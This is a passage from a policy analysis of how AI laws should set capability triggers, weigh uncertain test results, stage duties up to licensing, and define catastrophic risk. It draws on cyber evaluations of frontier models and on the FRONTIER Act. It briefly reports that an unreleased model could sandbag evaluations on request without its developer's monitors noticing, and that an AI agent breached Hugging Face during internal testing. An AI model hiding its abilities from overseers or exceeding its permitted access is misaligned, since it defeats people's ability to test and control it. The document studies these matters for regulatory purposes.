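OpenAI applied its top level for the first time in 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, an unreleased model, had Critical abilities in cybersecurity. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. OpenAI restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, monitored its reasoning during training, and paused internal work that did not meet the stricter controls.

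On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI concluded that the model did meet the Critical threshold. Experts had set Astra to work on a hardened browser, where it found previously unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that took over the computer when the browser opened a file. On a hardened operating system, it went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control. OpenAI also judged that its safeguards were now sufficient and released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

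Between the two announcements, OpenAI had not firmly established whether the model was Critical, but it acted as though it might be. The 2025 framework called for OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards for that level. OpenAI stopped only some activities and continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting the framework.

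An outside test gives some reason to ask whether Astra met the definition. Irregular, a security company, tested the model on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. According to *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra found several zero-days, including one in a widely used database system, but solved none of the challenges in the top difficulty class. Irregular concluded that the abilities it saw "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

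Both results can be right, since OpenAI's experts and Irregular attacked different systems and may have had different standards for "hardened". A company that wanted to avoid the Critical level could have cited Irregular's result and argued that one browser and one operating system were not "many" systems. OpenAI chose the more demanding classification, but a law would have to make a reluctant company do the same.

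Irregular's results also show how hard it is to rank tasks by difficulty. The testers classed the challenges by predicted difficulty, but the models' results did not match the predictions. Astra solved 30% of the Medium challenges and 39% of the Hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the Easy challenges, 15% of the Medium and 17% of the Hard. A trigger that took effect when a model "solves Hard challenges" would depend on those predictions.

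### Ten attempts at one network

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models, built a task very close to the one in the table. The task, called The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network. The model must explore the network, steal passwords, move from machine to machine and take data from a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

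In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, finishing it in 3 of 10 attempts. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI then tested a later version of the same model, which finished it in 6 of 10. If a law set the pass mark at 50%, the first version would seem to be below it and the later version above it.

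Ten attempts are too few to support that conclusion. Assume that the model has some true success rate p and that each attempt is independent. The chance of exactly k successes in ten attempts is then:

C(10, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(10 − k)

Here C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the ten attempts succeed. The lower end of a 95% interval for 3 successes is the value of p at which 3 or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time, which is about 7%. The upper end is the value at which 3 or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time, which is about 65%. The same calculation for 6 successes gives 26% to 88%.

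Both intervals include 50%, so neither result shows whether the model's true success rate is above or below the pass mark. A model with a true rate of exactly 50% would score 3 or less about 17% of the time, and 6 or more about 38% of the time. The results also do not establish that the later version is better at this task. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them, a gap at least this large would appear about 37% of the time.

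More attempts would narrow the interval but use more tokens. If a model kept succeeding 30% of the time, the whole interval would fall below 50% after about 30 attempts. A model with a 60% success rate would need about 110 attempts for the whole interval to be above 50%. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, so 110 attempts could use 11 billion.

The right threshold may not be 50%, because an attacker can try more than once. With a 30% chance of success each time, five independent attempts would produce at least one success about 83% of the time. At 7%, the bottom of the first interval, ten independent attempts would produce at least one about half the time. But real attackers may not get ten attempts, because a failure can alert the people defending the network. AISI's simulation has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos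 Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

Counting steps instead of finished attacks would have given a different result. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%, well above a 50% mark. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, averaged 16 steps, exactly 50%, and had never finished the attack. Partial scores help evaluators notice that a model is getting close, but if the feared harm is the theft of the database, a model that always stops halfway has not shown that it can cause it. However, testing the model alone does not show whether it came close enough for a skilled person to finish the attack.

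Models also got better at the test very quickly. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that two later models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, nearly complete the full simulation. Once every leading model does so, the score no longer shows which is more dangerous. AISI is building harder versions with active defences.

### How the set-up changes the score

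A test score depends on the model and on the tools, computing budget and marking rules that the testers chose. AISI caps its separate set of shorter cyber tasks at 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare models from different years. It acknowledges that scores under the cap understate what models can do. Without the cap, the latest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate the measure it uses to track their progress.

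A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in hours of a human expert's time, that it can complete with a given success rate. METR, a research non-profit, estimates time horizons for software work. In June 2026 it estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the results. If a law set the threshold at 40 hours, a standard working week, the scoring method would determine whether the law covered the model.

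The software around a model can matter as much. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up from ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with a set-up that used OpenAI's features for managing the information available to the model as it works. The standard set-up is better for comparing companies, but the second is closer to what a customer or an attacker could get out of the model.

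Astra's cybersecurity score depended on which flaws the test used. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test with 20 recently disclosed flaws. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the score fell to 39% on that version. But during the same test, Astra discovered and used two zero-days (previously unknown flaws), which is more worrying than its perfect score on the original test.

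If a trigger is based on the worst that people could do with a model, testers should use the set-up in which the model performs best. OpenAI tries to do this with the highest settings, the best available supporting software and a version of the model that almost never refuses. If it plans to publish the model's weights (its trained parameters), it may also fine-tune the model as an attacker would. It still treats the result as a lower bound, since somebody may later find a better method. A law could require testers to publish their set-up so that others can repeat the test, except where the test is secret, as with the US government's classified benchmark.

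A model can also pick up signs that it is being tested, and may then perform worse, or follow the rules more carefully, than in ordinary use. OpenAI reports in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that when testers asked Astra to underperform deliberately, it could do so without the company's monitors noticing. Nobody showed that Astra does this without being asked. But a low score is weaker evidence of safety if the model could have scored higher and the testers could not have known.

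At the end of November 2026, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI proposed shared capability thresholds based mainly on a more general measure, perplexity. It measures how well a model predicts text. If p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, then:

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and a better model would have a lower number. Perplexity avoids arguments about which dangerous tasks to test, and a developer can track it during training. However, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that values are hard to compare between companies and do not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify the values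 OpenAI has published, and perplexity is a weak indicator of any particular danger. It seems better suited to selecting models for closer tests, which is how compute is used now, and OpenAI itself would use it alongside other evaluations.

### Who should bear the doubt

Since many results will be doubtful, the law needs a rule for them. It could apply the trigger unless the developer rules out the dangerous ability, or only if the regulator proves it. With ten attempts, a 50% pass mark and 95% intervals, the two rules give these results:

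| Successes in ten attempts | Developer must rule the ability out | Regulator must prove the ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | Not triggered | Not triggered |
| 2 to 8 | Triggered | Not triggered |
| 9 or 10 | Triggered | Triggered |

Both versions of Mythos Preview fall in the middle row. For them, the burden of proof matters more than the difference between three successes and six.

OpenAI has sometimes treated models as over a threshold because it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence. In February 2026, it released the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity. Before then, it had explained in *Strengthening cyber resilience* that it was planning as though each new model could reach that level. Such precautionary triggering accepts some false alarms in order to miss fewer dangerous models.

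False alarms burden both developers and customers. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including efforts to find and fix vulnerabilities before criminals use them.

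Triggering too late can cost much more, but the amount depends on whether anyone can undo the mistake. Let p be the chance that the model has the dangerous ability, L the expected cost of triggering late if it does, and E the cost of triggering early if it does not. Waiting has an expected cost of p × L, and triggering now has an expected cost of (1 − p) × E. Triggering is cheaper when:

p > E / (E + L)

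If a false alarm costs $100 million and a late trigger costs $900 million, the law should apply the duties once the chance that the model has the dangerous capability exceeds 10%. If the developer runs the model only on its own servers and can withdraw it at the first sign of misuse, and this reduces the cost of a late trigger to $100 million, the threshold rises to 50%. The 10% threshold is a better fit for a company that publishes its model's weights, because it cannot recall the copies. The same test result could therefore justify a trigger for one form of release and not for another.

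There is a good argument for placing the initial burden of proof on the developer, which has the model and the computing power to run more tests and settle the question. Having to rule out the capability gives the developer a reason to keep testing, whereas if the regulator had to prove it, the developer would gain from leaving the result uncertain and might well stop at ten attempts.

But a developer cannot always show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. A test can rule out the ability only if models without it fail. As models improve, they pass the easier tests whether or not they are dangerous, so a pass does not show which they are. OpenAI acknowledges that some of its own evaluations can help rule out a capability level but cannot establish that a model has reached it. Under a strict precautionary rule, the worse the available tests, the more models the trigger would cover. If it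 covered every new model, it would no longer be useful as a capability trigger.

This favours dividing the burden of proof according to how demanding the duty is. An inconclusive result could be enough to require measures that are fairly light and easy to reverse, such as isolating the model from the internet, monitoring its use and testing it further by a fixed date. OpenAI took 25 days to get from "cannot rule out" to a finding on Astra, so a deadline of a few weeks does not seem unrealistic for a large company. For a long suspension, the regulator should have to produce positive evidence of the capability, because by then it will have had time to look for that evidence. A small developer may not be able to afford 110 attempts at a network, but the regulator could run them itself if the developer gives it access to the model.

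## Setting the duties at each stage, up to a licence

A trigger can impose duties that range from filing a form to asking permission before training begins. The stricter duties can prevent more kinds of harm, but they delay harmless models as well as dangerous ones.

| Duty | What it can prevent | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | A powerful developer that officials have never heard of or cannot reach in an emergency | A form and a fee |
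| Published safety plan | A developer making up its rules after a dangerous result comes in | Staff time, and some information that rivals can use |
| Outside audit | A developer ignoring its plan, or relying on one that was never good enough | Fees, and outsiders with access to secrets |
| Official testing before release | A release that relies only on the developer's own tests | Some delay, and a second place from which someone could steal the model |
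| Licence to release | The sale of a model that officials judge too dangerous | Delay for safe models too, and some mistaken refusals |
| Licence to train | The creation of a dangerous model | A decision made before anyone can test the model |

If the company with the network-attacking model had to register, officials would know whom to call. A published plan would commit the company in advance to some response to such a model, and an auditor could check whether it followed through. Official testers could repeat the attack on their own network. The company could still sell the model after meeting all these duties, unless it also needed a licence.

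A licence to release does not cover the months before release. OpenAI's agent breached Hugging Face during an internal test of an unreleased model, so a release licence would not have prevented the breach. A licence to train might have, but the authority would have had to decide before there was a model to test, based on the planned compute, the company's security and its record. A law could also require a developer to get permission for internal use, after its first tests of the model and before its staff put it to work.

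### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the lower half of the ladder. It has three tiers, and each higher tier keeps the duties of the one below.

| Tier | Who is in it | Duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | A public report on each new or substantially changed model by the day of deployment; incident reports |
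| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion over the past 36 months | Registration; a published safety framework that the company must follow; a yearly audit; regular summaries of the risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $5 billion and AI development spending of at least $10 billion over the past 36 months | Continuous assessment by a licensed verifier, with a report at least every six months |

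The registration clause requires a large developer to file a statement containing only names, addresses, owners and contact details. The developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current statement on file, and doing so costs it $10,000 a day. This resembles licensing, but the developer doesn't have to pass any test to register.

Under the bill, the government would license the verifiers but not the models they inspect. An organisation that wants to assess very large developers must show the Commerce Department that it is independent of the AI industry and submit its methods for approval.

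In the middle tier, an auditor checks whether a company followed its own framework. A company could pass even if its framework allowed it to sell the network attacker to almost anyone, as long as the framework met the department's minimum requirements. In the top tier, a verifier assesses whether the safeguards are good enough, which the bill defines as the model's expected benefits outweighing its catastrophic risk.

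Even the verifier cannot stop a release. The developer must reply in writing to each recommended correction within 14 days, and the verifier then gives an opinion on the reply. The bill lists penalties of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire a verifier, give it access or answer its reports, but not for refusing a correction. The department's regulations may still require corrections in some circumstances. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary may issue an emergency order.

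### One company's climb through the tiers

Suppose the law is fully in force when the company is founded. Its revenue in its first five years is $5 million, $40 million, $600 million, $1.8 billion and $3.5 billion. Its spending on AI development is $300 million, $900 million, $2.5 billion, $4 billion and $6 billion. In the second year, it trains the network attacker with 1.06 × 10^26 operations. The bill adds up the previous 36 months on the first day of each month, so at the end of each year the totals are roughly:

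| End of year | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $45 million | $1.2 billion | Frontier developer |
| 3 | $645 million | $3.7 billion | Large |
| 4 | $2.44 billion | $7.4 billion | Large |
| 5 | $5.9 billion | $12.5 billion | Very large |

At the end of the second year, the company has spent enough to count as large, but its revenue is $5 million too low. It can release the network attacker after publishing a report on it. The report must include any assessments of catastrophic risk that the company made under its safety framework. But a company in the lowest tier doesn't need a framework, so it could apparently leave that part empty.

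The company becomes large in the third year and has 90 days to register, publish a framework and hire an auditor. It becomes very large towards the end of the fifth year and has 90 days to hire a verifier, whose first report may take another six months. More than three years might therefore pass after the model became able to attack networks before an outsider has to judge whether the safeguards are adequate.

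Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsored the bill, defends the tiers by arguing that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). That is a good reason to spare small companies paperwork, but a weaker one to spare them scrutiny of a model they already know is dangerous. The bill's revenue test also leaves the same gap as California's, since a company with almost no sales could spend $20 billion and stay in the lowest tier.

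A capability trigger could fill this gap. The law could apply the top-tier duties to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations that shows a listed dangerous ability, whatever its developer's size, without extending them to the developer's other models. It would also have to require tests for those abilities.

Another bipartisan proposal, the planned SAFE AI Act, reaches about the same stage as the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks and emergency powers, but does not mention a licence.

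### Designs that make release wait

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed going further in September 2025. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy within 90 days. Developers of models above 10^26 operations would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Nobody could deploy such a model or publish its weights without complying.

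The bill would require developers to take part in the tests before releasing a model, but Biometric Update's account includes no requirement to pass them. The department would send the developer a formal report on the risks. A company that had cooperated fully could apparently still sell the model, even if the report was alarming. The bill is therefore a strict form of compulsory testing rather than a licence. The stated purpose of the bill, the U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), is to give Congress data for later decisions. According to MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, a sympathetic reading by a research institute that fears superintelligence, the department would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system, which could include licensing.

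Companies that break the rules would be fined at least $1 million a day. Biometric Update expects that to deter even the largest companies, but this seems doubtful. A company that only just qualifies for the FRONTIER Act's top tier has revenue of about $4.6 million a day, so the minimum fine would take less than a quarter of it. The latest action listed in LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, in a copy from June 2026, is the bill's referral to a Senate committee in September 2025, so the bill doesn't seem to have moved since then.

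A different Senate bill, which opponents blocked in September 2026, would have given the government 45 days' access to a model before release. OpenAI needed 25 days to move from "cannot rule out" to a finding on Astra, so 45 days might be enough for a well-equipped tester. But if the developer may release the model when a fixed period ends, whatever the testers have found, the government gains only time and information.

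Under a 1938 American law, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept thalidomide off the American market in the early 1960s by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere. In 1962 Congress required companies to wait for the FDA's approval. After that, an overworked agency would hold up drugs instead of letting them through by missing the deadline.

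ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes a licence with automatic approval for models similar to those that already have one. This would leave the authority more time for new kinds of model, but the law would need to define "similar" carefully. The network attacker has the same number of parameters, architecture and initial training data as it had before its last round of reinforcement learning, yet that round may have taught it to attack networks. To get automatic approval, a developer should probably have to show that its model has similar results on the dangerous-capability tests as well as a similar design.

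*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes something between a veto and a licence. According to the summary in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable. Regulators could also block models that pass set capability levels without matching improvements in safety, which is close to a licence requirement triggered by capability. Amodei does not give values for the levels and would leave them to a qualified agency.

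He also wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days, or longer if the agency extends the period, before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Safety work would be exempt. This rule would restrict one use of an unreleased model, which a release licence cannot do.

A month earlier, in October, Anthropic had circulated a draft bill that asked for less. It would let the government block models posing imminent threats of mass casualties or severe economic harm. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, found the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

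The bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, would begin by banning anyone from training, modifying or fine-tuning a system above 10^25 operations until a new Department of AI was fully staffed and had made its safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The length of the pause would depend on how quickly the department could hire. An administration that disliked the department could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, and a company could not end it by showing that its model was safe.

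### The case for requiring permission

A 2023 white paper by a large group of researchers made an influential early case for licensing. *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung, Schuett and Trager, summarises its argument, which starts from three problems. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and stay hidden without intensive testing. Developers cannot reliably make a model refuse harmful requests, because users find ways around the safeguards. Far more people can afford to run a frontier model than to train one, so if a model is stolen or openly published, many more people can use its dangerous abilities.

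Together these problems favour acting before release. A disclosure duty works best when someone can read the disclosure and correct the mistake, but nobody can recall weights that thieves have copied. The white paper said that self-regulation by companies was unlikely to protect the public adequately, and suggested that governments might license deployment and potentially development too. It left open whether licensing was "both warranted and feasible right now".

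A licence requirement also gives developers a reason to run good tests quickly, because they cannot sell the model until the results satisfy the authority.

The trade-off depends heavily on the size of the harm. Let d be the number of days that a licence delays a model, b the public benefit lost each day, H the harm from releasing a dangerous model, and q the chance that an application is for such a model and the review stops it. The licence is worth its delay when:

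q × H > d × b

If a review takes 60 days and each day costs the public $5 million in lost benefits, the delay costs $300 million. For a harm of $1 billion, the amount of property damage in the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk, the review would have to stop a dangerous model in more than 30% of applications to justify the delay, which is implausible. For a harm of $300 billion, within the range that OpenAI calls severe, one in a thousand would be enough. People who agree about the tests and the delay may therefore disagree about licensing only because they differ on how bad the worst case could be.

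If nine in ten applications are approved automatically and immediately, the average delay falls from 60 days to 6, and only a tenth as many dangerous models need to be stopped for licensing to be worthwhile. This works only if no dangerous models are approved automatically.

### How far the comparison with drugs holds

Amodei wants compliance to be compulsory, as it is for aircraft and medicines. Drug approval is the usual model for an AI licence. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist and historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examine the comparison in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a system in which the government requires certain experiments and grants or refuses a licence based at least partly on the results.

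They find that AI fits this system poorly in several ways. A drug is a fixed molecule for a stated use, while developers keep changing a model and customers find new uses for it. Drug regulators know roughly which harms to look for, but nobody can list all the harms a general-purpose model might cause or reliably estimate how likely they are. The harm from a drug falls mostly on the person who takes it, whereas a model can also harm people who never used it. And several companies may train, adapt and deploy one model, so it's unclear which of them should apply for approval.

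Some of these differences make licensing harder, but the spread of harm also makes it more attractive. A patient can weigh a drug's risks with a doctor, but a hospital whose network an AI model attacks had no say in the model's release, so there is more reason for a public body to decide. Carpenter and Ezell leave approval open as a later option. They suggest that governments learn from lighter kinds of AI regulation and wait for better tests, which fits a staged regime whose top step comes into force later.

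### Objections to a licence

The most serious objection is probably that the tests are weak. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) concludes that the evaluations and audits in OpenAI's proposed federal framework depend on methods that "do not yet exist". Daniel Ho of Stanford, quoted in Biometric Update on the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, says that testing before release is important "but it is not enough". He also wants the government to collect reports of harm after release.

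Weak tests are a bigger problem for licensing than for disclosure, even though audits and safety reports rely on the same tests. A bad test in a public report misleads readers, who can later correct it, whereas under a licence it can keep a useful model off the market or give a dangerous one official approval. Supporters of licensing can better reply that the authority need not rely on a single score. It could grant a licence on conditions, such as strong security and limits on who may use the model, and tighten them if reports of harm come in. Compulsory testing first, as in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, would also show whether the tests are good enough to support a refusal.

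Licensing may also protect the companies that already lead. The sponsors of S. 5616, a bill in the previous U.S. Congress, did not want new requirements to "bar new entrants". Anderljung and his co-authors answer that a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so a licence would affect only a handful of rich companies. That would leave out a university or a small start-up, but not a challenger that is about to catch up. If an application cost $20 million, it would take 0.2% of a $10 billion budget and 2% of a $1 billion one. Some of the co-authors also worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, and the white paper's summary calls suspicion of industry bias "healthy". Requiring a licence only after a test shows a dangerous ability would spare challengers whose models are harmless.

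The authority may not have the staff to decide quickly. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reports that a bill co-written by Obernolte would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. That is about 3% of what a single company must spend each year to reach the FRONTIER Act's top tier. But there would be few applications. Eight companies with three major models a year would submit 24, leaving about $4 million for each if the centre did nothing else. Congress could also charge applicants, as the FRONTIER Act would for registration. More funding would not fully solve the staffing problem, because people who can test these models can earn far more by building them.

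Delay can hurt the people a licence is meant to protect. A hospital could use the network attacker to find security holes in its own systems, but not while the model is under review. The authority could let trusted defenders use the model during the review, much as Anthropic restricted Mythos to a limited release. Early access would help most when attackers have nothing comparable. If a foreign developer published an equally capable model during the review, criminals could use it while hospitals without early access waited for the American one. The authority would then need a way to finish the review early, since holding the model back would no longer keep this ability from attackers.

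## Writing trigger terms that can be applied

Lawmakers have to put the condition for every trigger into words. US constitutional law sets a minimum standard of clarity, but a phrase can meet it and still leave a company and its regulator arguing for years about what the phrase means.

### How clear the Constitution requires a law to be

The US Constitution's guarantee of due process lets courts strike down a law that is too vague. The Supreme Court gave the standard explanation in *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972), a case about a protest outside an Illinois high school and a local ban on noise that disturbs classes. A law must give people a fair chance to know what it forbids, and it must give police, judges and juries a standard to apply, so that they cannot enforce it only against people they dislike. The Court upheld the ban because, although "disturb" is an open word, the ordinance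 covered only noise next to a school in session, which made its meaning fairly plain.

An agency can also deny companies fair notice by changing how it reads a law. In 2004 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) decided that a single swear word could make a programme indecent. It then penalised broadcasters for programmes they had aired before the change. In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside the findings because the broadcasters lacked fair notice. If the Commerce Department decided in 2028 that "catastrophic risk" covers models that merely assist human attackers, it could probably apply that reading to new releases but not fine a company for a release in 2027.

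Courts apply a looser vagueness test to economic rules. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Court upheld a Chicago suburb's rule that shops needed a licence to sell anything "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". A shop called Flipside had objected that nobody could tell which pipes and papers this meant. The Court reasoned that a business can be expected to read the law before it acts, and can often ask the authority what a phrase means. The Court also tolerates more vagueness when the penalty is a fine than when it is prison, and less when a law threatens free speech.

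The FRONTIER Act would regulate companies with large legal departments, mostly through civil penalties, so its definitions would probably survive a court challenge. A developer might argue that a model's output is speech and that the stricter test should apply.

*Hoffman Estates* also explains that a knowledge requirement helps because somebody who knows they are doing the forbidden thing cannot complain of surprise. But the requirement has to attach to a fact, such as a model having taken over a test network in 40 of 100 attempts. A developer cannot know in the same way that a risk is "unreasonable", because that is a judgement. According to the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act uses "knowingly" for inaccurate statements in a developer's public report on a model. Its definition of catastrophic risk has no knowledge requirement and depends on what is foreseeable,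 whether or not the developer foresaw it.

*Johnson v. United States* (2015) is a useful warning for anyone writing a rule about risk. A federal law set a minimum sentence of 15 years for people who illegally possessed a gun after three convictions for violent felonies. Its definition of a violent felony included any crime that "presents a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". To apply that clause, judges imagined the typical version of the crime, rather than looking at what the defendant had done, and decided whether its estimated risk was high enough. The Supreme Court tried to interpret the clause in four earlier cases before striking it down.

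A trigger based on whether "models of this kind" pose a serious risk would repeat the mistake, because an official would have to imagine the typical model and the typical user, then guess how much risk is too much. The Court said it did not doubt laws that apply a phrase such as "substantial risk" to what somebody actually did. A trigger is therefore easier to defend if it concerns one model, with its own test results, safeguards and customers. The official would still have to imagine the attack that the law is meant to prevent, because it has not happened yet.

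### Which words matter in "catastrophic risk"

California's S.B. 53 and the FRONTIER Act both define catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will "materially contribute" to a disaster of a certain size and kind. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 instead covered "critical harm", which required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Amendments in 2026 replaced this with a definition that closely follows California's.

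| Part of the definition | California, and New York as amended | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| People | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | Same |
| Property | More than $1 billion damaged or lost | Same |
| Scale | A single incident | Same |
| Help with weapons | "Expert-level assistance" with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Assistance "that is not publicly available" with any of those, or with a cyber weapon |
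| Acts of the model | A cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight | Nearly the same |
| Loss of control | The model evades its developer or user | Same |
| Exclusions | Information available elsewhere in similar form; lawful federal activity; harm involving other software to which the model did not materially contribute | Same |

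"Single incident" is harder to apply than the definition's numbers, on which lawyers would probably spend little time. Suppose a gang uses the network attacker against 120 hospitals, at an average cost of $10 million each, or $1.2 billion in total. If the gang released one program that spread by itself, this would look like one incident. If it attacked a different hospital every few days for a year, each attack, counted separately, would fall far below the threshold. If all those attacks used the same flaw, lawyers could argue either way.

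Adding "cyber weapon" to the definition could cover models that California's law leaves out. In California, a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight or escapes someone's control. A gang that picks the targets, watches the model work and approves each step might be exercising such oversight, so the risk of its attacks could fall outside the definition no matter how many patients die. Under the FRONTIER Act, the model could qualify by helping the gang make a cyber weapon. The company would then dispute what a cyber weapon is, since the bill does not define the term and the same program can test a network or attack it.

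The bill's replacement for "expert-level" may create a gap. If a foreign developer publishes a model that gives good advice on making a pathogen, one could argue that the advice is now "publicly available", so an American model that gives the same advice no longer meets the definition. The exclusion for public information avoids this problem because it counts only sources other than foundation models (the broad, general-purpose models that the law covers), but the clause on weapons lacks that qualification. California's wording does not have this gap, although "expert-level" leaves unclear which expert is meant.

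The exclusion's phrase "substantially similar form" will matter most for biology. A model might combine 40 published papers into one set of instructions and correct the user's mistakes along the way. Those instructions would not have been public, even though every fact in them was.

"Materially contribute" leaves open how much of the harm the model has to account for. If a gang would succeed in 10% of its attacks without the model and 30% with it, the model accounts for about two-thirds of the successes. If the gang would succeed in 25% without it, the model accounts for only a sixth. None of the definitions gives a minimum share. The exclusion for harm involving other software does not settle the question, because it repeats the phrase.

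"Foreseeable" and "material" cause the most trouble because every model must be assessed against them and neither has a numerical threshold. The company might say that nobody could foresee an attack its tests had not shown, while the official might say that a competent developer would have run better tests. It is also unclear whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of 60 deaths is a material risk. Securities law has long used "material" for what would matter to a reasonable investor, but that test does not fit risks to hospital patients, who are not making an investment decision. The outcome for the network attacker would therefore depend mainly on the meaning of "foreseeable", "material" and "meaningful human oversight", which lawmakers would not settle by doubling or halving the 50-death threshold.

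### A benefit–risk standard with no scale

The FRONTIER Act's top tier is even more open to interpretation. Verifiers must judge whether a very large developer has reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The U.S. House text requires them to consider the probability and size of both, but does not specify whose benefits count, over what period, or in what unit.

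Let B be the yearly benefit, p the yearly chance of a catastrophe and L the loss if it happens. In money, the model passes when:

B > p × L

Suppose the network attacker brings its customers and developer $20 billion a year in benefits. One verifier counts all of it. Another counts only the $2 billion that the model adds to what the company's previous model already provided. The smallest catastrophe that meets both the human and the financial threshold would cost about $1.7 billion, if each of 51 deaths counts as $13 million, roughly the figure that US transport officials use. The highest chance of catastrophe that each verifier could accept is:

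| Loss from the catastrophe | With $20 billion in benefits | With $2 billion in benefits |
|---|---|---|
| $1.7 billion | Any chance, even certainty | Any chance, even certainty |
| $300 billion | 6.7% a year | 0.67% a year |
| $10 trillion | 0.2% a year | 0.02% a year |

Both verifiers would be following the definition, yet one would accept ten times as much risk as the other. Both would also accept the certain death of 51 people, which is an odd result for a law about catastrophes. This follows from comparing total benefits with total risk. A company could pass without making the model safer by finding more customers, if those customers added less risk than benefit.

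Comparing the cost of a further safeguard with the harm it would prevent would avoid this. Judge Learned Hand made that comparison in his test for negligence in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Suppose a safeguard costs $200 million a year and cuts the chance of a $300 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%, reducing the expected loss by $1.5 billion. Under Hand's test, the company should pay for the safeguard. The model would pass the bill's standard without it, because $20 billion in benefits already outweighs $3 billion in expected loss.

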